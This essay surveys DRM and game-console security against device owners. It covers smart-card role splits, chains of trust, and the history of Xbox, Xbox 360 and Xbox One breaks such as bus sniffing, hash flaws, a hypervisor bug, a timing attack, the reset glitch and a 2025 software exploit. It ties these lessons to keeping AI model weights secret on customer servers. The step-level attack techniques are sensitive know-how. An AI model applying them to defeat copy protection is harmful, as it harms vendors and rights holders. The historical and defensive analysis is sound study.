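# Lessons from DRM and console security where the adversary owns the hardware

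## How a device keeps a secret from its owner

Digital rights management (DRM) is the set of technical measures that let a company control what buyers do with a game, film or program after they have paid for it. Game consoles go further than most products, because the whole machine, from the processor up, runs only software that its maker has approved. Both depend on a secret hidden inside the product, usually a cryptographic key. The device must keep that secret from a motivated owner, meaning someone who lawfully holds the device, can open and probe it at leisure, and wants to extract what it hides.

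Most computer security assumes that the owner is not the attacker. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a firmware company's notes on a talk about the Xbox, contrasts PC security, which protects the owner from outsiders, with Xbox security, where the owner is the threat. An old Microsoft maxim holds that a computer stops being yours once a bad guy has unrestricted physical access to it. Weston (2018), in *Hardening With Hardware*, put the maxim on a slide and added "We aspire to do more". Millions of console customers have that kind of access.

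Console makers accept this position because they sell the hardware below cost and make the money back on games, so copying reduces the income that covers the loss. The engineer Andrew Huang's slides from CHES (2002), a conference on cryptographic hardware, list what the first Xbox had to prevent: copying, cheating, running Xbox games on ordinary PCs, and using the subsidised console as a cheap PC.

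The same problem now exists for artificial intelligence. A trained AI model consists of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. Developers of closed models normally keep the weights on their own computers and sell access. In 2026 vendors began to offer closed models that run on a customer's own servers, with hardware protection meant to hide the weights from that customer. Consoles and film players have had to keep secrets from their owners for more than twenty years, and the results are documented in detail.

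### Who holds the device and who owns the data

*Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* (Schneier and Shostack, 1999) analyzes the structure of this problem for smart cards, plastic cards with a small processor that serve as phone cards, bank cards and pay-TV passes. With an ordinary computer, one person usually holds the machine, chooses its software and owns its data. A smart card system splits those roles among five or six parties. The cardholder carries the card, and the data owner controls the data in it. The terminal is the phone, cash machine or set-top box that the card plugs into. The other parties are the issuer, the chip's manufacturer and the software's developers. Each split makes possible an attack that could not otherwise exist, such as a cardholder stealing from the data owner.

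Schneier and Shostack give two characteristics of attacks by a smart card's holder against the owner of the data on it. The card has to act as a secure perimeter while controlling almost nothing about its surroundings, and the attacker has it "on his own terms", so he can take it to a laboratory, run any experiment he likes, and destroy as many cards as it takes to learn how they work. Pay-TV cards had already suffered badly from such attacks by 1999. The viewer also kept the set-top box at home, so he could make the card and the box work together for him, though the designers had treated them as separate interests. A console owner likewise holds the equivalent of the card, the terminal and the power supply.

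Besides money, the listed motives include impersonation, invasion of privacy and a desire for notoriety, so a system can attract skilled attackers who have no use for what it protects.

Schneier and Shostack suggest making particular attacks harder, with better protocols and tougher chips, or removing the split, which they think is more effective and less prone to failure. For example, if a phone card stores a cash balance, its holder can gain by raising it. Storing only an account number keeps the balance on the phone company's computers, so the holder can at most guess or steal account numbers. The analysis is qualitative, with no costs or timings, and the chips it describes are much weaker than a modern console's. Schneier (2021), in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, still thought its lessons "no less applicable today".

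A company that sells games, films or closed model weights must change what it sells to avoid keeping secrets from the device's owner. It can hand the data over openly, or keep the data on its own servers and sell access. If it wants to ship the data and still keep it secret, it can only harden the device.

### The parts of a protected device

Hardening a device begins with deciding which parts to trust. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019), a presentation of the Xbox One's design for Microsoft, treats everything the processor reads from flash storage, the hard drive or even main memory as untrusted. According to 3mdeb, the designers trusted only the processor, because its 28-nanometre structures are too small for an owner to alter at a reasonable price. They also assumed that somebody would expose and attack every pin.

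The device keeps its secrets inside the processor. The boot ROM is the first code the processor runs, and nobody can update it because the factory fixes it in the silicon. The processor also has fuses, microscopic switches that a program can blow but never restore. The Xbox 360 of 2005 has 768 of them. Fuses are good for storing a number that differs from unit to unit, and for keeping a count that can only go up.

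Each unit typically has a device key, a secret unique to that machine. Many products also need a shared secret that is the same in every unit, because every machine has to be able to read the same disc or update. An owner who extracts the shared secret exposes every unit, whereas extracting a device key exposes only the machine it came from.

The boot ROM and the keys beside it make up the root of trust, which everything else starts from and nothing else checks. The chain of trust is the start-up sequence that follows, in which each stage checks the next before running it, usually by verifying a digital signature. The vendor signs its software with a private key that it keeps at headquarters. The device holds only the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not produce them, so an owner who reads it still cannot sign software.

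Two more parts, the hypervisor and encrypted memory, work after start-up. The hypervisor is the small, most privileged program that controls what operating systems and applications may do; on the Xbox 360 it takes up 128 kilobytes. For encrypted memory, a circuit inside the processor scrambles data on its way out to the memory chips and unscrambles it on the way back. A stronger version also keeps a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, inside the processor and checks it when the data returns, to detect tampering. Space for hashes is limited, so the Xbox 360 could encrypt all of its memory but hash only the hypervisor.

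Witchel's *Security*, a set of lecture slides on the first Xbox, separates privacy (nobody reads the sensitive data) from integrity (nobody changes it). A console needs integrity to keep its data private, because an owner who can run their own code at the highest privilege can have the processor decrypt the data without finding the keys.

### From the power button to the game

Suppose a console of this general kind has a game disc in the drive.

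1. The owner presses the button and the processor starts running the boot ROM. The owner cannot alter that code, but does control the power, clock and reset lines that feed the chip while it runs.
2. The boot ROM copies the next program, the boot loader, from a flash chip on the circuit board into memory inside the processor, decrypts it and checks its signature. The owner can read and rewrite the flash chip at will. If the boot loader has changed, the check fails and the machine stops.
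3. The boot loader compares its version with the count in the fuses, and stops if the two disagree. This keeps the owner from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw. It then derives the keys for the following stage, partly from the device key. On the Xbox One, 3mdeb notes, keys are available only at the stage that needs them and then disappear. From outside, the owner can still measure how long each operation takes and how much power it draws.
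4. The boot loader unpacks the hypervisor and the operating system into main memory and starts them. The memory chips are outside the processor, so the owner can put probes on the wires in between. The probes pick up scrambled data if the designers encrypted the memory, and everything if they did not.
5. The console loads the game. On some consoles the disc drive decides whether the disc is genuine, and the drive is a separate device with its own software, which the owner can open and reprogram. The hypervisor checks the signature on the game, marks its code as executable and lets it run. From this point the owner also chooses what goes in: saved games, discs, USB devices, network traffic.

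A film on a personal computer needs a different kind of protection, because the owner's operating system is already running and the studio trusts none of it. One solution is to run the player inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a part of the processor that hides its memory and code even from the machine's administrator. The hardware then issues a remote attestation, a signed statement identifying the code and the chip it is running on. A server checks the statement and only then sends the decryption key, a step known as key release. The owner can still change everything outside the enclave, including the operating system and the wires to memory. According to Witchel's slides, attesting to software's starting state is also often not enough to keep it secure while it runs. For example, a genuine player with a bug passes the same check.

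### Four ways in

Exploiting a software bug takes the least equipment. The owner loads a malformed saved game or web page, which makes a program signed by the vendor run the owner's instructions.

Listening on a bus means tapping the wires between chips while data passes along them. For a memory bus, the usual tool is an interposer, a circuit placed between the processor and memory to read or change the traffic.

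Glitching means briefly disturbing a chip's power, clock or reset line so that the chip skips or corrupts an instruction, ideally the one that would have rejected a bad signature. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) describes how a researcher successfully used two voltage glitches in succession against the console's boot code.

The last route is to strip the chip's silicon layer by layer and recover its circuits or stored bits. This is slow and expensive and destroys samples, but people still do it. 3mdeb reports that one group bought several Xbox consoles for this purpose.

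### What the vendor can do afterwards

When a product connects to the internet, its maker can respond to a break by patching the flaw and having the update blow a fuse, so that the old version will not start again. It can also prepare for breaks by changing keys from version to version. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference talk abstract, describes such a scheme on that console, where an exploit against one version does not help decrypt later updates. The maker can revoke keys known to have leaked by refusing to serve them new content or updates. It can also ban modified machines from its online service. sergioprado.blog's *Breaking the console*, a history by the engineer Sergio Prado, gives the example of the PlayStation 4, whose owners lose access to Sony's network if they remove its restrictions, a loss that outweighs the benefit for people who play online.

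A vendor can fix a boot ROM flaw only in consoles it has not yet built, so those already sold stay vulnerable. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) reviewed three years of Nintendo's Wii. Nintendo had issued nine firmware updates and sold 73 million consoles, 30 million of which had vulnerable boot loaders. About a million people were using the Homebrew Channel, a program for running software that Nintendo had not approved.

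Revoking a leaked shared key also locks out every honest customer whose device depends on it. An owner who keeps the device offline avoids both patches and bans. No update can retrieve a film, game or set of model weights that someone has already copied.

### One unit or every unit

A break that works on every unit of a product, called a class break, matters more than one that works only on the unit studied. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) illustrates the difference with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and the work must be repeated for each lock. A design flaw in an electronic hotel lock may let an attacker make a card that opens every door, and anyone with the attacker's software can then do the same without the skill.

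If a break costs *F* to find and *v* to apply each time, and *N* people use it, the cost per person is *F*/*N* + *v*. Suppose a class break costs $100,000 to find and $20 per console to apply, while reading a device key out of a chip costs $50,000 for every chip. These prices are invented, but at any prices the cost per person of a class break falls as more people use it, while the cost of reading out a key is incurred again for each chip.

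| People who benefit | Class break, cost each | Separate chip reading for every console, cost each | One chip reading, then free copies of the contents, cost each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,020 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 1,000 | $120 | $50,000 | $50 |
| 1,000,000 | $20.10 | $50,000 | $0.05 |

Microsoft wanted an attack on the Xbox to cost more than ten games, about $600. With these prices, the cost of the class break falls below $600 per owner once 173 owners share it. Designers like device keys because they keep the cost at $50,000 per owner, however many people want access. This holds only while each owner has to open their own machine. If every unit contains the same film or model, and the decrypted file works elsewhere, opening one unit is enough and the last column applies.

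### Measuring how long a protection held

Schneier observed in *Attack Trees* (1999) that "security" has no meaning until one also asks "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" For the devices discussed here, the answer to the first question is the motivated owner. The second question needs more care than it seems to.

The best-known attempt to record how long devices took to hack is a table by Michael Steil, a member of the group that examined the Xbox 360's security. In *Playstation 3 Hacking*, Steil (2010) gave most devices a single figure: four months for the first Xbox, twelve for the Xbox 360, eleven days for the iPhone. Readers disputed the figures in the comments, and their objections about the Xbox 360 were reasonable. The twelve months referred to a break of the hypervisor that led to Linux on the console. Hackers had altered the disc drive's software in 2006 to run copied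 games, but Steil left this out of the table as a separate matter. One reader dated the arrival of practical home-made software as late as the turn of 2010. Each of these is a reasonable date for when the Xbox 360 was hacked.

Time held is therefore the time from public sale to one of three named events. The first public break comes when somebody shows openly that the protection has failed, in a talk, a paper or a release of keys. The usable break comes when ordinary owners can defeat the protection with a download or a cheap part and no special skill. The first copy comes when protected material, such as a game, a film or a set of weights, appears outside the devices meant to contain it. These events don't always happen in that order, as the Xbox 360's copied discs show.

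How long a device lasts also depends on when counting starts. In the slides by bushing and colleagues, the PlayStation 3 lasts four years, or twelve months if counted from when Sony removed the official option to install Linux. Counting from public sale makes products comparable, but it includes periods when few people were trying to break them.

All three measures share a bias that no choice of dates can remove, because a break kept private has no public date. An Australian company announced PSJailbreak, a commercial device for breaking into the PlayStation 3, in August 2010. Its developers must have had a working exploit before then, but outsiders can only guess for how long. In 2021 a hacking group said that it had obtained root keys of the PlayStation 5, and a reader of Schneier's post remarked that the group had not published the details. Someone who broke a system only for private use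 would have no reason to announce it at all. Every figure for time held is therefore an upper bound on how long the system resisted, and a product has no recorded break if nobody has publicly claimed one.

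## Xbox and Xbox 360

Microsoft first sold the Xbox on 15 November 2001, in America (Copetti, *Xbox Architecture*). It had little time to develop the console and built it from ordinary PC parts, including an Intel Celeron processor and a hard disk, with a cut-down version of Windows 2000 as the operating system. *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) describes in detail how the console's protection failed. Steil belonged to the Xbox Linux Project, whose members wanted to run Linux on the console and found several of the flaws.

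### Hidden code in a support chip

A PC processor fetches its first instructions from a fixed address, normally in a flash chip on the circuit board. An Xbox owner could replace that chip, rewrite it, or attach another one that overrode it, so Microsoft needed start-up code that the owner could not swap. Microsoft put the code in the southbridge, a support chip that connects the processor to the drives and controllers, because the console needed a custom southbridge anyway. Putting the code in the processor would have been safer, but a custom processor would have cost far more than a standard Celeron.

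The hidden code had to fit into 512 bytes. It set up the hardware, decrypted a boot loader from the flash chip with the RC4 cipher, and compared four bytes near the end of the result with a fixed number. If they matched, the processor ran the boot loader, which decrypted and checked the Windows kernel. The kernel then checked the digital signature on each game. The hidden code contained the 16-byte RC4 key, which was the same in every Xbox.

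Each time the console started, this code and its key travelled unencrypted from the southbridge to the processor over a very fast bus called HyperTransport. The designers had kept the key out of main memory, where someone might intercept it. According to Steil, a former Microsoft employee confirmed that the developers thought nobody could intercept data on HyperTransport.

### Reading the key from the bus

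*Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) describes how Andrew "bunnie" Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, took his Xbox apart. He first read out the flash chip and found start-up code at the expected address, but its decryption routine produced only noise. The console still started after he overwrote this code, so the processor had to be reading its first instructions from somewhere else.

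Huang believed that the dead code was a deliberate decoy. According to Steil, it was an old version of the hidden code that Microsoft's build tools had included by accident. If they had included the current version, anyone could have read the key straight from the flash chip.

Huang considered several ways to get at the real code. Stripping the southbridge layer by layer would have required a specialist facility and an electron microscope. Tapping main memory would have meant connecting to 128 data lines with four adapters at about $600 each, and the key might never have appeared there. The processor's bus had at least 64 data lines. The bus from the southbridge had only ten signals, which ran in straight lines across the circuit board, and some were labeled.

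The remaining difficulty was the speed of the bus. Commercial analyzers for such buses cost more than $25,000, not counting the logic analyzer needed to drive them. Huang designed a small circuit board that passed the signals to an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, which recorded them. The board cost $33, and a suitable FPGA would have cost about $50. Huang gives the total cost as around $50 per board. He did the work in three weeks of spare time, including five days of waiting for the board.

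The recording had no addresses, so Huang did not know which of the captured bytes were the key. He had a program try every run of 16 consecutive bytes until the decrypted output stopped looking random. A 512-byte block has only 497 such runs. Guessing the key without the recording would have taken up to 2^128 attempts, or about 10^20 years at 100 billion attempts a second, the speed of the largest public project for guessing keys that Huang mentions.

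The $50 excludes the FPGA board Huang already had from his thesis research, and Steil points out that Huang also had MIT's hardware laboratory and a great deal of expertise. Even so, the designers had evidently judged the risk by the cost of professional equipment, which a skilled student could do without. Huang warned companies shipping secrets in hardware that users "will eventually–and perhaps quickly–know your secrets".

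Huang's main conclusion was that a fast bus is not a sufficient defence. Encrypting the bus would keep the wires constantly busy, raising the power needed to drive them more than tenfold, and a single wrong bit could corrupt a large block of data. He recommended trusting no bus and having the hidden code check a digital signature, so that the code would contain nothing secret, though a signature check probably would not fit into 512 bytes. He also warned that an owner might alter the program in main memory after the check, and suggested periodically hashing the critical parts of memory to make this harder.

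### The same key in every console

RC4 uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Anyone with the key could therefore read Microsoft's boot loader and write a new one that every Xbox would accept, because every Xbox held the same key.

Owners without Huang's skills could soon buy a modchip, a small circuit that overrides the console's own flash chip. Early ones needed 31 wires. Modchip makers then noticed that an Xbox would start from an external chip if its own flash chip seemed empty. Microsoft had included this feature for the assembly line, and using it cut the number of wires to nine. Some companies later sold chips with spring-loaded pins, which needed no soldering. A modified console could run home-made software, as well as games from recordable discs or its hard disk. In the earlier cost formula, *F* was three weeks of a student's spare time, and *v* fell to the price of a cheap chip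 and a few minutes' work.

Giving each console a different key would have kept *v* high, but it would have made manufacturing awkward, because the key was part of the silicon and the factory would have had to encrypt each flash chip separately.

### A weak hash in the revised version

The key should not have been enough to replace the boot loader, because the hidden code was also supposed to detect changes to it with the four-byte comparison. This check could not work with RC4, which generates a stream of bytes from the key and combines it with the message by exclusive-or. Changing one encrypted byte therefore changes only the matching byte of the decrypted program, so the last four bytes still decrypt correctly whatever the owner does to the rest.

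According to Steil, the leftover old code used a different cipher, RC5, and fed each decrypted piece into the decryption of the next, so a change anywhere would have corrupted the end. Microsoft seems to have replaced RC5 with RC4 without realising that the check depended on this feedback.

When Huang's findings came out, Microsoft changed the key, added a separate hash and had new southbridge chips made, throwing away thousands of finished ones. The slides for Steil (2005) quote a company's notice of an inventory write-off for the obsolete chips. Microsoft built the hash from the compact Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA) because very little of the 512 bytes was free. TEA makes a poor hash because flipping certain pairs of bits together leaves the result unchanged, a weakness that John Kelsey, Bruce Schneier and David Wagner had published in 1996. The Xbox Linux Project found that it could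 alter a jump instruction in the boot loader to lead to its own code without changing the hash.

The project had extracted the new hidden code only two weeks after the revised consoles appeared, without a bus tap. The group used a compatibility feature that Intel processors still had from the PCs of the 1980s to make the processor skip the hidden code and start from ordinary flash. The hidden code remained accessible, so a small program could then copy it out.

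Microsoft had also revised the chip too early. A hacker called visor had found another flaw, which Huang reported in an addendum to his paper. If the check failed, the hidden code was meant to halt the processor by running off the end of the address space. AMD processors, which Microsoft had used in its prototypes, stop there. The Intel processor in the finished console continues from address zero, where the owner could have placed instructions. The revised chip still had this flaw, and Microsoft did not pay for a second revision. Steil thinks a second revision would have made modchips "virtually impossible".

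### One lock for Linux users and pirates

According to Steil's slides, a single security system had to stop Linux, home-made software, copied games and unlicensed games. People with different aims therefore had to break the same system and could use each other's findings. Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, and according to Steil, no Linux hackers attacked it.

The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only three consoles of very different design. Steil concedes that the Xbox may have had the worst protection of the three, and he was arguing as one of the Linux users Microsoft had locked out. The history of the saved-game exploit is more convincing, because the Linux group developed it and pirates stood to benefit.

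All Xbox games ran at the processor's highest privilege level, probably for speed. Several loaded saved games without checking the length of items such as the player's name, so an altered save on a USB stick could overwrite the game's memory and take over the console. The group had a working exploit in January 2003. It told Microsoft and offered to help fix the flaw quietly in return for a way to run Linux that would not allow copied games. Microsoft did not respond, and in July 2003 the group published the exploit, with its code obfuscated and restricted to running Linux. It expected others to remove the restriction eventually.

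Control of the console also gave the group access to the hard disk, where it found that the main menu program checked the hash of every file it loaded except two fonts. The code that read fonts also had a bug, so an unopened Xbox with altered fonts could start Linux from its own menu.

Microsoft fixed a bug in the Xbox's menu program, but hackers reinstalled the old version, which still had a valid signature. Microsoft blacklisted that version, so hackers switched to another program on the disk that had the same bug. When Microsoft blacklisted that one too, hackers switched to a third, which came on every disc of a game with online features. Blacklisting it would have stopped those games from working. A signature remains valid after somebody finds a bug in the signed program, and this caused trouble again on the Xbox 360.

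### What Microsoft changed in the Xbox 360

The Xbox 360 went on sale in the United States on 22 November 2005. A week later, Engadget's *The hypervisor and its implications* (2005) described the hypervisor as part of Microsoft's plans for a "hack-proof" console. This time Microsoft had negotiated with IBM for the right to build its own security circuits into the processor, so the boot code and keys no longer had to travel over a bus.

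The Xbox 360's boot ROM held 32 kilobytes, 64 times as much as the first Xbox's hidden code, so it had room for a proper public-key signature check. Each console had its own device key, burned into fuses at the factory, which protected the other keys stored on the machine and part of its start-up software.

The Xbox 360's processor encrypted program code in main memory with a key that changed at every start. It stored hashes of the hypervisor in its 64 kilobytes of internal memory. Games no longer ran with the highest privilege. The hypervisor made program code read-only and prevented data, such as saved games, from running as code. An overlong player name could still crash a game, but it could no longer take over the machine by itself.

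The fuses also counted updates to prevent downgrades. The first Xbox had no such count, so hackers could keep reinstalling the old menu program.

### The disc drive

The first break of the Xbox 360 left the hypervisor intact. In May 2006 a hacker using the name commodore4eva released altered software for the Toshiba-Samsung disc drive in some of the consoles. Genuine game discs have deliberate defects that an ordinary burner cannot reproduce. The drive checked for these defects, and the hypervisor could not verify the result. The altered software made copied discs pass by reading the expected results from data stored elsewhere on the copy.

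A copied game contained the same program Microsoft had signed, so it passed the signature check. Owners could now play copied games but still could not run their own software. They had to open the console and connect the drive to a PC, but needed no new chip.

Microsoft had little control over the disc drive's security because the drive manufacturers wrote their own protection, mostly by adapting existing products. It responded to altered drive software by overwriting it through system updates. It also introduced a new disc format with more checks and banned modified consoles from its online service. Manufacturers made later drives harder to alter, and some owners eventually drilled into the drive's chip to reprogram it.

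### A check on half a number

The hypervisor itself had a serious bug for a few weeks. Anonymous Hacker (2007), in *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, gives its history:

- On 31 October 2006 Microsoft released the first version with the bug.
- On 16 November the hackers had their own code running in the hypervisor.
- On 30 December they demonstrated it publicly.
- On 3 January 2007 they gave Microsoft the full details.
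- On 9 January Microsoft released a patch. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Time for an Xb0t 360?* gives 7 January.
- On 28 February they published everything.

A program asks the hypervisor for a service by number, and the hypervisor rejects numbers that are too large. The number was in a 64-bit register, but the check compared only the lower 32 bits. The following instructions used all 64 bits to calculate where the service's address was stored. On the Xbox 360, the upper bits of a memory address determine whether the processor applies encryption and hashing. By setting one of these bits in the service number, an owner could make the hypervisor fetch the service's address from unprotected memory and then jump wherever the owner wanted.

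The owner also needed a way to write to unprotected memory, and the 2005 game *King Kong* provided one. It loaded small graphics programs from its disc without checking any signature, and the graphics processor could write to main memory directly. An owner who had altered the disc drive could run a copy of the game with different graphics programs. The drive break therefore helped owners break the hypervisor as well as run copied games.

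This gave owners complete control of the console. They could run Linux and read the console's device key out of the fuses, though nobody had broken the encryption or learned any of Microsoft's private keys. Huang still praised the design, writing in a blog post, *xbox 360 hypervisor privilege escalation vulnerability*, that the architects had executed their solution "almost flawlessly". According to the dates in the advisory, Microsoft shipped the bug for only 70 days and released a patch six days after receiving the details.

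### Going back to old firmware

After the patch, an owner with newer firmware had to install a version from those 70 days to use the bug. The fuses were meant to prevent this. The firmware in the flash chip included a version count that had to match the fuses, and a check value calculated from that count with the console's device key. Without the device key, an owner could not calculate the check value for altered firmware.

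In August 2007 a hacker called Arnezami published a way to find the value by timing. The boot loader compared the stored value with the correct one byte by byte and stopped at the first difference, so a guess with a correct first byte took slightly longer to fail. The owner could try up to 256 values for the first byte, keep the one that took longest to fail, and then move on to the second. Finding a 16-byte value this way takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts, instead of up to 256^16, or about 3 × 10^38.

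Each owner had to repeat the process because the value differed between consoles, but a machine could do the guessing. The console then accepted the old firmware, and the owner could run Linux and read the device key. Microsoft changed the comparison in an update in early 2008, which ended the attack on consoles that installed it.

Domke and Steil (2009), who led the Free60 project to bring Linux to the Xbox 360, noted in an August statement that Microsoft's updates had disabled the game-based hack. They also repeated Steil's earlier argument that console makers should open their machines to Linux and homemade software.

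That November Free60 published a more convenient method. One of Microsoft's boot loaders had a factory mode that skipped the check tying firmware to a particular console. Free60 used this to start the vulnerable 2006 hypervisor and had a support chip trigger the bug each time the console started, so owners needed neither the game nor an altered drive. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw in August with an update that replaced the boot loader and blew another fuse, so the new method worked only for owners who had not installed it.

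### The reset glitch

The next break worked regardless of which updates an owner had installed. Hackaday's *run unsigned code on any xbox* (2011) reported it on 29 August and noted that, unlike the 2009 method, it also worked on the redesigned "slim" consoles. In Free60's *Reset Glitch Hack*, the hack's inventor, GliGli, explains that a normal signal on the processor's reset line restarts the processor, but a far shorter pulse, sent while the processor is running slowly, leaves it running and corrupts what it is doing. If the pulse arrives while the boot loader is comparing the hash of the next program with the expected one, the comparison can succeed even if the hashes differ. The console then runs whatever code the owner has put in the flash chip.

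About one attempt in four succeeded. A small added chip timed the pulse, and GliGli altered the software of a support chip so that the console kept restarting until an attempt worked. This could take a few minutes. GliGli credits another hacker, tmbinc, with the view that the Xbox 360 was very secure against software attacks but not designed to withstand timing attacks and glitching.

On the slim consoles GliGli also had to get past the RC4 encryption of the second boot loader, whose key was derived from the device key. The weakness that had broken the first Xbox's security helped here too. GliGli had the unencrypted boot loader from older models and guessed that the new one began with the same bytes. Combining the known bytes *p* with the encrypted bytes *c* gives the key stream, *k* = *c* ⊕ *p*, which can then encrypt any other short program. GliGli used it to insert a few instructions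 that printed out the device key. The glitch had disabled the hash check that should have caught the change.

Microsoft could not remove the flaw from consoles it had sold, because the flaw was in how the processor responded to a pulse on a wire. It also could not revoke the boot loader that GliGli attacked on the slim models. That loader had a valid signature and did not check the fuses that record revoked versions, so the boot ROM would continue to accept it.

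Microsoft made the attack less convenient. Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details*, a history by an engineer who later improved the technique, describes an update that gave older models the split boot loader of the slim ones. This forced owners to use a less precise form of the glitch, and for almost six years people waited several minutes for a console to start. Better methods followed, and by 2021 the engineer had removed the need for an added chip, because a controller already inside the console could send the pulse and nothing checked the signature on that controller's software.

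Only new hardware stopped the glitch. Around 2014 Microsoft introduced a circuit board called Winchester, which filtered the reset line and cut off the signals that attackers used for timing.

GliGli said the aim was to run native code on a console the owner had paid for, not to enable piracy. But an owner who controls the start-up process can also switch off the checks on games, and companies sold glitching chips to the public.

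### A software break in 2025

Winchester consoles had not been hacked until February 2025, when a hacker called Grimdoomer released an exploit that works without soldering or opening the case. *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, Grimdoomer's account on icode4.coffee, calls the hypervisor one of the most secure pieces of code Microsoft ever wrote, with only one earlier software bug, which probably came from the compiler. Grimdoomer had looked for flaws about fifteen years before without success, then tried again after seven years as a professional security engineer. The new attempt took two and a half months.

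The hypervisor offered 65 services at launch and 120 by the end of the console's life. Grimdoomer went through them and found none that could be exploited directly. One service, however, ran small programs that Microsoft had signed for jobs such as updating the console, and it usually accepted any of them, however old. Grimdoomer extracted around 25 of these programs from about 85 system updates and found one that kept its working data in memory that was encrypted but not hashed.

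The processor hashed only the hypervisor, so it could not detect changes to the rest of memory. An attacker still had to write data that would decrypt to something useful. Another service let ordinary programs encrypt data of their choice, and the attacker could read the encrypted form back. The encryption changed each time a program reserved the memory, but it had only 1,024 variations, so the attacker could repeat the process until the variation matched. The exploit then replaced the signed program's data while the program was unpacking an update, causing it to overwrite part of the hypervisor.

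The first version of Bad Update succeeded about 35% of the time, could take 20 minutes or more, and had to run again after every restart. Dubey (2025), in *Xbox 360 jailbreak gets easier with Bad Update 1.2*, reported in August that a new version succeeded 80% of the time and that two test runs finished in about 33 and 44 seconds. Time Extension's *You Can Now Hack Any Xbox 360* (2025) confirmed that the exploit works on Winchester consoles and described a version that starts from a USB stick and the trial edition of a music game.

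Grimdoomer reported the flaw to Microsoft. According to Free60's *Bad Update Hack* (2025), the newest firmware on 1 October 2025 was still the November 2019 version that the exploit attacks. Microsoft could still block the signed program in an update.

### Time held

The first public break of the original Xbox came about six months after it went on sale, and copied games were running on the Xbox 360 about six months after its release. The 360 was much better than the original at keeping out homemade software.

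| Console and measure | Event | Date | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox, first public break | Huang's paper | 26 May 2002 | 6 months |
| Xbox, usable break and copied games, with a modchip | Modchips on sale | After Huang's findings, exact date uncertain | Uncertain |
| Xbox, usable break without a modchip | Saved-game exploit | July 2003 | 20 months |
| Xbox 360, first public break, and copied games | Altered drive software | May 2006 | 6 months |
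| Xbox 360, first public break of the hypervisor | Demonstration | 30 December 2006 | 13 months |
| Xbox 360, usable break for home-made software, consoles without the August 2009 update | Free60's method | November 2009 | 4 years |
| Xbox 360, usable break for home-made software, any firmware | Reset glitch | August 2011 | 5 years 9 months |
| Xbox 360, usable break without opening the case | Software exploit | February 2025 | 19 years 3 months |

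The twelve months in Steil's 2010 table for the Xbox 360 fit a count ending on 16 November 2006, when the hackers first ran their code in the hypervisor. They first showed it to others 44 days later. The Xbox saved-game exploit existed for about six months before its release. Outsiders know of both delays only because the people who found the flaws later published the dates.

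## Xbox One

The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its boot code until March 2026. According to the Microsoft staff profile *Tony Chen*, Chen was an engineer who had helped start the company's online gaming service. He moved to console security in 2011 and designed the new console with AMD, which made its processor. In the abstract of a 2019 talk, Chen wrote that hackers had modified every console since the first Atari to play copied games. By then, nobody had cracked the Xbox One for piracy or cheating in nearly six years.

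### The price of an attack

The first Xbox exposed its key on a bus between chips. For the Xbox One, Chen's team trusted only the processor die. The team expected owners to probe every pin and assumed they could replace any other part with a circuit that imitated it.

The rule that an attack should cost more than ten games, about $600, also limited what the Xbox One team defended against. Semiconductor manufacturers have analysis and debugging equipment that can defeat almost any protection in silicon, but it costs thousands of dollars. 3mdeb reports that the team did not try to stop an owner who could pay that much.

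The ten-game rule concerns what each owner has to spend, so the cost of discovering an attack hardly matters once many owners share it. In the earlier formula, *F*/*N* + *v*, *v* alone then has to stay above $600. A $30 modchip breaks the rule even if its inventor worked on it for years. The rule also assumes that everyone who wants to play a copied game needs a modified console.

### A second processor on the die

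The Xbox One's protection starts in a small ARM processor that AMD calls the Platform Security Processor. 3mdeb describes it as a separate chip, but *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)*, a page by Emily, Torus and tuxuser on a wiki that Xbox One hackers maintain, places it on the same die as the main processor. The location matters because an owner could tap the wires to a separate chip.

The security processor starts before the main processor. According to *Bootloaders*, by Emily and tuxuser, the security processor runs the factory boot ROM and then two more stages from flash storage. A boot loader then sets up the rest of the console, and a final program starts the host operating system.

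The security processor also protects the keys while the console is running. To open a game file, the host operating system appears to send the file's header to the security processor, which decrypts the file's key and returns it. The host then decrypts the rest of the file. Only code on the security processor can use the long-term keys. On the Xbox 360, by contrast, an owner who controlled the hypervisor could read the device key.

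According to 3mdeb, code can reach the console's global key, which protects the first boot loader, only while the boot ROM is running, so someone who breaks the operating system a few seconds later cannot use it. The security processor also records a hash of each boot stage in special registers. A commenter on Hacker News says the console can use its protected state to prove to Microsoft's servers that it is genuine and unmodified, a form of remote attestation.

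Keys also change from one software version to the next, in what the RE//verse abstract calls a "morphing key tree". 3mdeb compares the console's handling of keys to RIoT, a Microsoft design for small connected devices. In RIoT, each stage calculates a secret for the next one from its own secret and a hash of the next stage's code:

*s*ₙ₊₁ = *H*(*s*ₙ, *h*ₙ₊₁)

Here *s*ₙ is the current stage's secret, *h*ₙ₊₁ is the hash of the next stage's code, and *H* is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. The current stage then erases its own secret. An owner who breaks the kernel in version 5 of such a system gets the kernel's secret but cannot work back to the earlier ones. Version 6 has different code and therefore different secrets, which the owner cannot calculate without the earlier ones. Fuses stop the owner from going back to version 5 after installing version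 6.

As further protection, the processor decrypts a game as it loads and encrypts it again with a different key before writing it to main memory. An attacker who probes the memory wires therefore sees data encrypted with a different key from the data on the disc.

The console runs its software in three separate virtual machines under a small version of Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor. The host manages the other two, one of which runs games and the other apps. The system files are read-only, and an update replaces them as a whole, so restarting the console returns it to a trusted state.

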